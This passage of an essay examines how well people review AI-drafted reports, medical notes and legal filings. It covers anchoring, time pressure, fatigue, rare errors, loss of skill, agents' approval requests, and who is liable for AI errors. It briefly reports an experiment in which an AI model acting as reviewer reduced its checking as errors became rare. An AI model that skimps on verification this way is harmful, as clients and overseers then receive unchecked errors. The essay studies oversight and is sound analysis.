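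Physicians who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could also be due to chance. But six of the 43 physicians in the group that judged first sometimes departed from the procedure, for instance by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Without those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the other group's, and the difference became statistically significant. If some doctors skip steps in a trial, busy consultants probably will too, so a firm that relies on this remedy should have its software hide the draft until the reviewer has entered a view.

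The firm should also hide the reviewer's answer from the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, and an analysis that repeats them is of little use as a second opinion.

A reviewer can't form a view on all 200 statements in a report before reading it, but she could write down roughly what nurse-to-bed ratio she expects and which risks the report should cover. The list of risks is one of the few defences against omissions, but it works only if she still has the skill to write it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland whose detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI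 routinely. The study only compared the three months before with the three months after, so other changes may explain the fall.

Another approach is to show the reviewer how the AI reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

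| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong. Doctors did worst with the ranked list, perhaps because it looks as though someone has already weighed the alternatives. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for that, because these doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw almost no explanation. Part of the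 gain may come from the AI itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare answer. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared.

Links to sources seem to have helped the students in Worledge and colleagues' study, and they give a reviewer a more reliable basis for checking a draft than the AI's account of its own reasoning. But a link helps only if the reviewer opens it, and the AI won't have linked to a document it overlooked.

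Firms mention training most readily as a remedy, but the evidence for it is thin. The 20-hour course didn't prevent the Pakistani physicians from following wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. RSNA, the radiologists' society, reports that Dratsch has proposed teaching users how a system reasons, showing them how probable each output is and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment didn't test any of these measures.

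A firm can also enforce checking, for example with software that blocks approval until the reviewer has opened every cited source. This makes agreeing almost as slow as checking, which removes much of the temptation to skip the check, but the reviewer can still open a source without reading it. The process is also slow. At three minutes a source, a report with 45 citations, like the one KPMG withdrew, would take two and a quarter hours.

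The time spent checking reduces the time the AI saves, which may not be much. Researchers at New York University found that drafts shortened response times for patient messages by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Researchers at Dartmouth, who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, warn in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. If a draft saves 20 seconds, a doctor who spends an extra 30 seconds checking it against the patient's record loses more time than the AI saved.

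## How attention falls as volume rises

A doctor with five AI-drafted messages can easily spend an extra 30 seconds checking each one. With 200 messages, the extra checking would take an hour and forty minutes. Firms buy AI partly to produce more, so their reviewers may have more to check than when people wrote every draft.

The detection rate can then fall for four reasons, though people often call all four fatigue. The reviewer may have less time for each item, tire during a long session, look less carefully because errors have become rare, or lose skill over months because AI does work she used to do. These problems need different remedies, since a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who has only six minutes per report.

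### Less time for each item

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on reviewers' time as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

When V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a shallower review. V is the number of outputs to review in a period, L is the time one output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period at that depth. Naito calls this constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much time a consulting report needs or how quickly quality falls when the reviewer has less time.

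Suppose a firm's AI produces 60 drafts a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The firm needs 20 hours of review a day. If its only reviewer has six hours, she can review 18 drafts properly and leave 42 unread, or spend six minutes on each draft. If the firm has told clients it reviews everything, it has to limit each review to six minutes, hire more reviewers or produce fewer drafts.

Whether a reviewer catches more errors by checking every draft briefly or fewer drafts fully depends on how detection improves with time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, assume that each extra minute of review finds fewer errors than the one before. In the simplest version of their curve, a review of r minutes finds a share 1 − e^(−κr) of the errors, where κ is the reviewer's skill at checking. If 20 minutes finds 80% of errors, six minutes finds about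 38%. Spending six minutes on every draft would then catch about 38% of the day's errors, while spending 20 minutes on each of 18 drafts would catch 24%. But if the reviewer needs five minutes to open the sources and understand the question, a six-minute review may find almost nothing.

The best evidence that shorter reviews are more lenient comes from the US Patent Office. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used data on more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades, and each promotion cuts the hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions to separate the effect of time from differences between examiners, and controlled for years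 of experience.

As patent examiners' time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The inventors of the additional patents were less successful at the European and Japanese patent offices, which suggests many of these patents were weak.

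Whether time pressure makes reviewers more lenient or stricter depends on the default outcome. An American examiner must grant a patent unless she can give reasons to refuse it, so running out of time favours the applicant. Someone reviewing an AI draft is in a similar position, because explaining a rejection takes more work than clicking to approve. In the patent study, which didn't involve AI, trained professionals became more lenient in real work when they had less time.

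Radiology studies suggest a smaller effect of speed. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. A radiologist who missed 20% of abnormalities would miss 25% at twice the speed. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's curve, a reviewer who missed 20% would miss about 45% in half the time. The curve is an assumption, and the radiology estimate comes from a very different task, so neither gives a reliable figure for reports.

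Bartolucci and Vivo also explain why a sensible reviewer might check less when she is busy. Suppose a task takes a person exactly an hour without AI. With AI, she reviews a draft in 20 minutes, but one draft in ten contains an error that escapes her and later takes the team five hours to repair. The average task now takes 50 minutes. If tasks arrive at random and one team handles them in turn, the average wait before anyone starts a task is:

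λE[T²] / (2(1 − λE[T]))

Here λ is the rate at which tasks arrive, T is the time a task takes, and E means the average. If tasks arrive fast enough to keep the team busy 80% of the time without AI, the average wait is two hours without AI and about three and a half hours with it. The wait is longer with AI, even though the average task is shorter, because the occasional five-hour repair delays every task behind it.

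As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more people. In the model, a reviewer who wants to minimise delay therefore lets more drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. This can lengthen the queue, because errors that get through have to be repaired later. If she halves her review time to ten minutes and the share of drafts that go out with errors rises from 10% to 15%, the average task takes 55 minutes instead of 50. AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing and repairing its work takes less human time than doing the work without it.

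The model has no supporting data, and it assumes that errors return to the team that missed them. A consultancy's client may never notice an error, or may pay for the repair itself. The firm would then have less reason to slow down than the team in the model does.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of very fast review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, cited internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx looked for treatments that didn't match the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One of those doctors said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

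At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle". His account suggests that Cigna designed the process to avoid individual review, and that the 1.2 seconds wasn't a result of tired doctors losing attention.

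In July 2023, Cigna called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a simple process for speeding up payments (Cigna, 2023). It says the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims checked this way, and that nobody is denied care because the check happens after treatment. Doctors can also resubmit a claim with a corrected code. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's Payer Issues) adds that, by Cigna's account, mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

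At the reported average, a doctor spends one minute on a batch of 50 cases. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anything the doctor can do in that minute counts as individual review. A denial could still be correct without individual review, since matching codes is a mechanical task. But few appeals would not show that the denials were correct, because one Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. The patient in ProPublica's report appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside doctor found the test justified seven months after it was done.

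Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, has described similar pressure in a different part of the company's work. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...*, report that she found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Day said her bosses told her to work faster. If her account is right, Cigna tracked its reviewers' speed more closely than the errors they caught.

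Cigna's customers sued in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, which is an act promise. In March 2025 a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed. Three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna showed that the system had not handled their claims (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge allowed others to claim that Cigna had breached its duty to the plan's members. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that a decision in which a medical director merely "pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language.

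A court ruling on such a motion generally assumes that the allegations are true, so the judge has not decided what Cigna's doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

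### Fatigue within a session

A reviewer with plenty of time for each item can still tire. Research on this began with the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. In experiments published in 1948, he asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

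Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, and another is that monotony lets the mind wander. Researchers also disagree about what declines. A watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or merely more reluctant to report one after a long uneventful period. Another difficulty is that watching a dial is much duller than most professional work, where people can pause, go back and look things up.

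*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) looked for the effect in hospital records. Seven radiologists at two British hospitals had checked 5,191 colon scans for cancer and polyps (growths that can become cancerous). Follow-up tests confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of the scans that radiologists checked first on a given day, but in 7.6% of those they checked fifth or later. The odds of finding either fell by 7% with each successive scan.

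If patients were equally likely to have polyps at every point in the day, the detection rate must have fallen by more than a third. A radiologist who found 80% of cases on the first scan would find about half on the fifth or later. The assumption could be wrong because staff may have moved urgent cases forward, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order.

The study also helps separate fatigue from lack of time. At one hospital, the radiologists sped up during the day, from about 20 minutes for the first scan to 16 for the fifth or later. At the other, the time they spent on normal scans stayed the same, but detection fell at both. Radiologists who took 16% longer than their colleagues had a detection rate only 1% higher. Throughout the day, about 90% of the findings that doctors followed up proved correct. That share would probably have risen if the radiologists had only become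 more reluctant to report doubtful cases.

A much larger trial, of nearly 1.2 million women, found no such effect. British breast screening uses two readers, who often see each batch of mammograms in the same order and so may both be tired by the end. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2016 that having the second reader go through the batch in reverse did not increase the number of cancers found. If fatigue had seriously lowered detection within a batch, reversing the order should have helped. A mammogram takes much less time to read than a colon scan, which may explain part of the difference in results.

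Studies of night work also conflict. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* cites research that found more errors at night, especially after midnight. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists through analysis of correction* examined 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists and found that reviewers corrected 25% of the daytime reports and 22% of the night ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Like any override rate, the correction rate is ambiguous, because a tired reviewer may also correct fewer mistakes.

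The evidence supports giving a consultancy's reviewers breaks during long, repetitive work, but it doesn't establish a number of reports after which quality falls.

### Errors that have become rare

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task meant to resemble airport luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and they seem to want stronger evidence before they report a find.

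Professionals show a similar effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways; for example, radiologists in a test know that someone is watching. Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect in a laboratory study of radiologists when prevalence varied between 2% and 28%, so the effect may depend on how rare the target is and on whether radiologists know they are in a test.

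These experiments used images, and a false sentence on a page is harder to spot than a wrench in a suitcase. But a reviewer of reports also has to decide when to stop looking. If she has opened 300 citations and found every one correct, she may reasonably skip the next. Naito argues more generally that as AI models make fewer errors, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

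A reviewer can check less without being bored or careless. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, tested an AI model as the reviewer of AI drafts. The model's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the true error rate, the model made about one and a half more lookups for each doubling of the rate.

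A human reviewer or her manager could reason the same way. At an error rate of 2%, an unchecked draft leads to an average of 12 minutes of later trouble, while a full check takes 27 minutes. Skipping the check is then rational if an error causes ten hours of trouble and no other harm. A firm that counts only its own repair time, and not the harm to the client, will stop checking too soon.

### Loss of skill over months

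A rested reviewer with ample time can still miss an error if she has lost the skill to recognise it. This loss of skill would lower κ in Bartolucci and Vivo's curve. If κ fell by half, a reviewer who used to find 80% of errors in 20 minutes would find 55% in that time, and would need 40 minutes to find 80%.

The most direct evidence is the Polish study of endoscopists, who found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced it. The number of procedures in the study also rose, from 795 in the three months before the change to 1,382 in the three months after, including those done with AI. If the doctors were busier, haste or tiredness could explain some of the drop in detection. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, because doctors used AI for only some of the later procedures.

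A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then compare how well both groups perform without it. No such trial seems to have reported results for endoscopists, so the Polish study is a reason for concern but doesn't establish how much skill people lose, or how quickly.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect research from other fields that supports the same conclusion. They argue that using automation gives people fewer occasions to seek evidence and test ideas, and that novices may never develop the knowledge they need to oversee the system. This is a position paper, and much of the research it cites doesn't measure professional review. The concern about novices is still serious for consultancies and law firms, because today's junior staff will be the senior reviewers in ten years. If AI writes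 their first drafts, they will need another way to learn how a sound draft is put together.

### When AI leaves more attention for hard cases

AI can also reduce how much people have to review. The clearest example is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial from Sánchez's review. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read each of the others. AI therefore helped decide how much human attention each woman's images received, though radiologists still saw all of them.

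The early results showed that AI-supported screening found more cancers with less reading, but not whether the reduced reading had caused other cancers to be missed. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, and it found that it was no worse. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

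MASAI shows that less human review can go with better results when the software is good at directing people to the right places. It doesn't prove that radiologists did better because they had more attention to spare, since the software also marked suspicious areas, which may have helped them directly.

Some proposals would have AI handle normal screening examinations without a radiologist. *Radiologist burnout* says this could relieve overworked radiologists, but warns that reading many normal images helps them remember what normal anatomy looks like. Removing these cases might reduce fatigue and make abnormalities more common among the remaining cases, but it might also slowly erode radiologists' skill.

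A consultancy could copy the MASAI approach by assigning a second reviewer to reports with high stakes or uncertain sources. It would be harder to tell whether the sorting worked, because a false figure in a staffing report may never be discovered, whereas a cancer that screening misses often becomes apparent within a couple of years, and Swedish hospitals record it.

### When total errors rise

As before, the number of errors left after review is V × p × (1 − d), where V is now the number of statements. A better AI lowers p, the share of statements that are wrong. It may also lower d, the detection rate, because errors become rarer, and it may lead the firm to raise V. The table's miss rates of 7% and 30% come from Wolfe's volunteers and are only illustrative.

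| Situation | Statements | Errors before review | Share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 10,000 | 200 | 7% | 14 |
| Better AI, same volume | 10,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Better AI, three times the volume | 30,000 | 60 | 30% | 18 |

With the better AI, the reviewer is worse at her job by the usual measure, but clients receive fewer errors. Total errors rise only if the firm increases its output by more than about 2.3 times. Even then, each client is better off because the error rate per statement is still lower. The total matters more to an insurer that covers the whole firm or a court that receives all the filings.

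Higher volume does more harm when the AI stays the same and the firm hires nobody. Suppose each draft in the earlier example contains one error on average. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of 18 drafts misses between three and four errors a day. If the firm raises the number to 60 a day and she spends six minutes on each, she misses about 37. Output slightly more than triples, but about ten times as many errors reach clients.

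The firm may not notice, because it sees only the errors its reviewer catches. She would catch 48 errors a day if she fully reviewed all 60 drafts, but with six-minute reviews she catches 23. A manager who knows only that corrections have halved could conclude that the AI has improved.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. His argument is about institutions such as courts and patent offices, which cannot control how much people send them. He excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the number of patients limits the load. A consultancy differs from both because it decides how many reports to sell, so giving its reviewers six minutes per draft is management's choice.

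No one has established a general curve for how the quality of professional review falls as volume rises. Estimates of how steeply it falls vary, and they come from tasks as different as patent searches and colon scans. Even in radiology, where researchers have studied the problem for decades, *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* notes a lack of scientific measures of workload. A claim that a reviewer can safely handle, say, 40 reports a day therefore needs evidence from the same firm and the same kind of report. Naito suggests that institutions use their own records to plot errors against daily workload, then keep the load below the point where errors start to rise.

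### What AI agents add

An AI agent can ask for permission many times before it delivers anything. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The agent also produces plans, intermediate results and records of the tools it used, often faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking only the final output is not enough, because it misses some errors and comes too late to prevent harmful actions.

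Several agents working together add to reviewers' workload. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They also point out that agents work best in software, where programs can test the output and mistakes surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work, so an increase in output adds more to reviewers' workload than it does in software.

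Suppose the reviewer with 60 drafts a day now oversees agents that each ask for approval ten times per draft. If she spends 30 seconds on each request, the approvals take five of her six hours and leave one minute to review each finished draft. The firm could honestly tell clients that a person approved every step, but she would have more time to find errors if the agents asked her less often. Limiting approvals to actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing a client, would give her back most of that time.

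## Who answers for an error, and for a false claim of review

A reviewer who has one minute left for each finished draft still puts her name on it. If the draft is wrong, the client needs to know what to expect from the fourth promise, answerability. Answering for an error can mean compensating the client or being punished by a court or regulator. One often happens without the other, because a fine goes to someone other than the client.

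### Lawyers, auditors, doctors and consultants

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. Her firm normally shares responsibility for a breach. A judge who suspects a breach can order the lawyer to explain herself, as happened to the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Boston et al. v. Williams* (2025) in the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia.

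The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, also covers advice that never reaches a court. It applies lawyers' existing duties of competence and supervision to generative AI, and the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. Tools built for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", especially if the lawyer has had good experience with them. An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong. The criticism has force because a long run of correct answers leads reviewers to stop looking. The opinion's example is generating ideas, where a bad suggestion does little harm, but a busy lawyer could read the permission more broadly.

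English judges have been stricter. In the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister cited a nonexistent case to argue that a council must house a homeless man while it reviewed his application. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check its output against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would with a trainee's work. The court also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that it would ask in future cases whether they had. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority added in August 2026 that relying on AI output is not a suitable defence, according to Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026).

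In an audit, the engagement partner leads the work and answers for its overall quality, including the supervision and review of the team. Regulators can punish the partner as well as the firm. After the British construction company Carillion collapsed, for example, the Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million and the partner £350,000.

The treating clinician answers for care under ordinary negligence law, and the test is whether she acted as a competent clinician would have. An AI-drafted note becomes hers when she signs it. She seldom pays a claim herself, because state schemes cover NHS hospitals and family doctors in England, and an insurer or employer usually pays in the United States. She mainly risks her licence and reputation.

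Management consultants generally have no professional licence that could be revoked. They can be held liable under the contract and the general law of negligence and misrepresentation, so the effect of a promise to be "fully responsible" for a report depends heavily on the contract's liability clauses.

### What the contract and the insurer take back

*Rethinking Contracts in the AI Era* (Kiley, 2026), a presentation by an Australian commercial lawyer, includes a typical clause that limits each party's liability to the total value of the contract and excludes "consequential loss" (roughly, indirect losses such as missed profits). Kiley argues that such caps suit routine failures like delay and rework, but an invented authority or a missed issue can cost the client far more than the fee. AI may also reduce the fee, which would lower the cap.

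Suppose the consultancy charged the hospitals $200,000 for the nurse-staffing report, and the false nurse-to-bed ratio led them to spend $3 million on agency nurses they didn't need. If the contract caps liability at the fee, the hospitals can recover at most 7% of the loss. If it counts the agency bill as consequential loss, they may recover nothing. If AI then lets the firm charge $120,000 for the next report, the cap drops by 40%, although a false ratio would do just as much damage. Deloitte likewise refunded the Australian government a share of its fee, about a fifth, rather than an amount based on any harm the report had done.

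Law firms have less freedom than consultancies to limit their liability. The ABA's model rules bar a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal representation, and English solicitors cannot cap their liability below the level of their compulsory insurance. The promise "We remain responsible for your work" is therefore usually worth more from a solicitor than from a consultancy that has capped its liability at the fee.

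A promise to pay also depends on the firm having the money, which for most firms means having professional indemnity insurance. Kiley warns that insurers may start to exclude AI, ask about it before offering cover, or attach conditions. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion in 2025 for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It is unclear how many firms have accepted such an exclusion. Netting (2026), writing about indemnity claims against financial advisers in *Why low-cost AI still needs a human at the helm*, says no insurer will accept "AI checked it" as a defence.

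This gives firms a reason to tell their insurer that a person checks everything. If that is untrue, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim, and a false statement about review could then cost the client the insurance that was supposed to pay for the error. (English solicitors' compulsory cover largely protects their clients against this.)

### The argument that liability is guarantee enough

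Holding the signer liable for errors may not protect the client. Her loss may be much smaller than the client's, and even a large loss may not make her check the work. Some would say that clients needn't care how a review works, because a signer who bears the loss if the work is wrong will check it. Clients have always hired lawyers on roughly this basis, and it leaves the choice of checks to the firm, which knows its own work best.

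A client and her lawyers can lose very different amounts over the same errors, as an Oregon dispute over a family winery shows. Joanne Couvrette sued her brothers for $12 million. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that her side filed three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge dismissed her case permanently and ordered her lawyers to pay about $110,000 in fines and opponents' fees.

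The $110,000 is less than 1% of the $12 million Couvrette had sought. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because her claim might have failed and the judge thought she shared the blame. Her brothers said she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and her lawyers offered no evidence against this. But none of the $110,000 was compensation for her. To get any, she would have to sue her own lawyers and would normally need to show that she would have won the original case.

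Most penalties are far smaller. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from the Oregon case and a $30,000 fine by a federal appeals court. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that more than 220 cases reached federal dockets in that quarter, so most of those responsible had probably paid little or nothing by the end of March. The sanctions tally is incomplete, and some penalties come months later.

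| Where | What the lawyer or firm paid | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, June 2026 | C$31,150 in costs, reportedly a Canadian record | The legal regulator |
| New York, October 2026 | Nearly $39,000 | The opposing lawyers |
| Alabama, a bankruptcy case | More than $55,000, paid voluntarily | Law firms for the hospital and its lender |

The Ontario figure comes from Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). The New York lawyer had given his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports the third payment, by the law firm Gordon Rees. None of the three payments went to the lawyer's own client.

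Clients can lose much more than their lawyers do. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a judge who entered a default judgment against a defendant because of the defence lawyer's filings, so the defendant lost without a decision on the merits. Money may also be the wrong remedy. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after an appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. But some lawyers win despite the fabrications because they were right on the merits, according to Damien Charlotin, who keeps the public list of such cases and is quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

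### Whether people who face a penalty check

A rough calculation shows why small fines may not change behaviour. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer three hours, worth $1,200. If 5% of her unchecked briefs contain an invented case, somebody notices half of those, and the fine is $3,000, skipping the check costs her an average of $75 per brief in fines. If being caught also costs her $100,000 in lost work, the average rises to $2,575, which is more than the cost of checking. So reputation probably deters more than the fine, and it deters best where somebody is likely to notice the error.

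Some lawyers don't check even after being caught. An Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the error and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to a judge quoted by Scientific American. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

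Firms sometimes respond to the threat of penalties. Gordon Rees, for example, adopted a policy that requires someone to check the citations in every brief.

New cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). By 23 November, the database held 2,334 cases, including 117 from the fourth quarter. New cases should fall if penalties work, but Charlotin credits the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered".

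The recent figures will probably rise as older decisions are found. The four quarterly figures leave about 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin presumably found most of the additional cases later. If the same happens with 2026, part of the decline will disappear.

The earlier growth in the count is also hard to interpret, since it may have reflected wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by opponents and judges. The count could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful, and it can now fall because models invent less, even if lawyers check no more than before. Bloomberg Law notes that many entries involve people without a lawyer. These people have no professional licence at stake. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford's law school, filtered the American entries for cases involving lawyers or paralegals and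 found 114.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is mostly limited to decisions in which the court found or implied reliance on hallucinated material, so it will seldom include arguments that cite real cases but misread them. If fear of sanctions makes lawyers check only that cases exist, the database's count could fall while misreadings continue.

The argument from liability also depends on the client finding out, which is much less likely with a confidential memo than with a court filing. Liability is therefore a reasonable safeguard for court filings but a weak one for most consulting advice, where contracts also tend to limit liability most.

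### The moral crumple zone

The person who answers for an error may have had little chance of preventing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

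A professional reviewer is in a similar position if her firm gives her 60 drafts a day and six minutes for each. The log includes her name but not the name of the person who set the quota.

Defenders of professional responsibility reply that lawyers and doctors, unlike a pilot surprised by a machine at night, choose their tools, know that AI makes mistakes, and can refuse to sign. This is convincing for a partner or a sole practitioner. An employed doctor whose hospital bought the AI scribe, or a junior consultant whose manager wants the report by morning, has much less choice. They can also refuse to sign, but refusing may be worse for them than signing.

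An English case from April 2026 involved both kinds of responsibility. A paralegal used AI for research, and a consultant solicitor signed a statement of truth, a formal declaration that a document is accurate, without checking the document. A director of the firm then filed a legal argument that bore her name but that she said she had not reviewed. Opposing lawyers found the errors, according to Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026), and the judge referred both solicitors to their regulator. Both could have read the documents, so this was not a crumple zone. The judge also held people above the paralegal to account, which is what the court in *Ayinde* had asked of the profession's leaders.

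American courts have been less consistent with lawyers who only sponsor a filing. A lawyer from another state usually needs a local colleague to take part in the case. In the Oregon case, the local lawyer said he did not write, review or sign the briefs, and the judge still ordered him to pay $14,000. In Delaware, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he had broken the conduct rules but fined only his two colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The Delaware lawyer's candour may explain the difference. In both cases, the client had a second lawyer named on the file who apparently had not reviewed the work.

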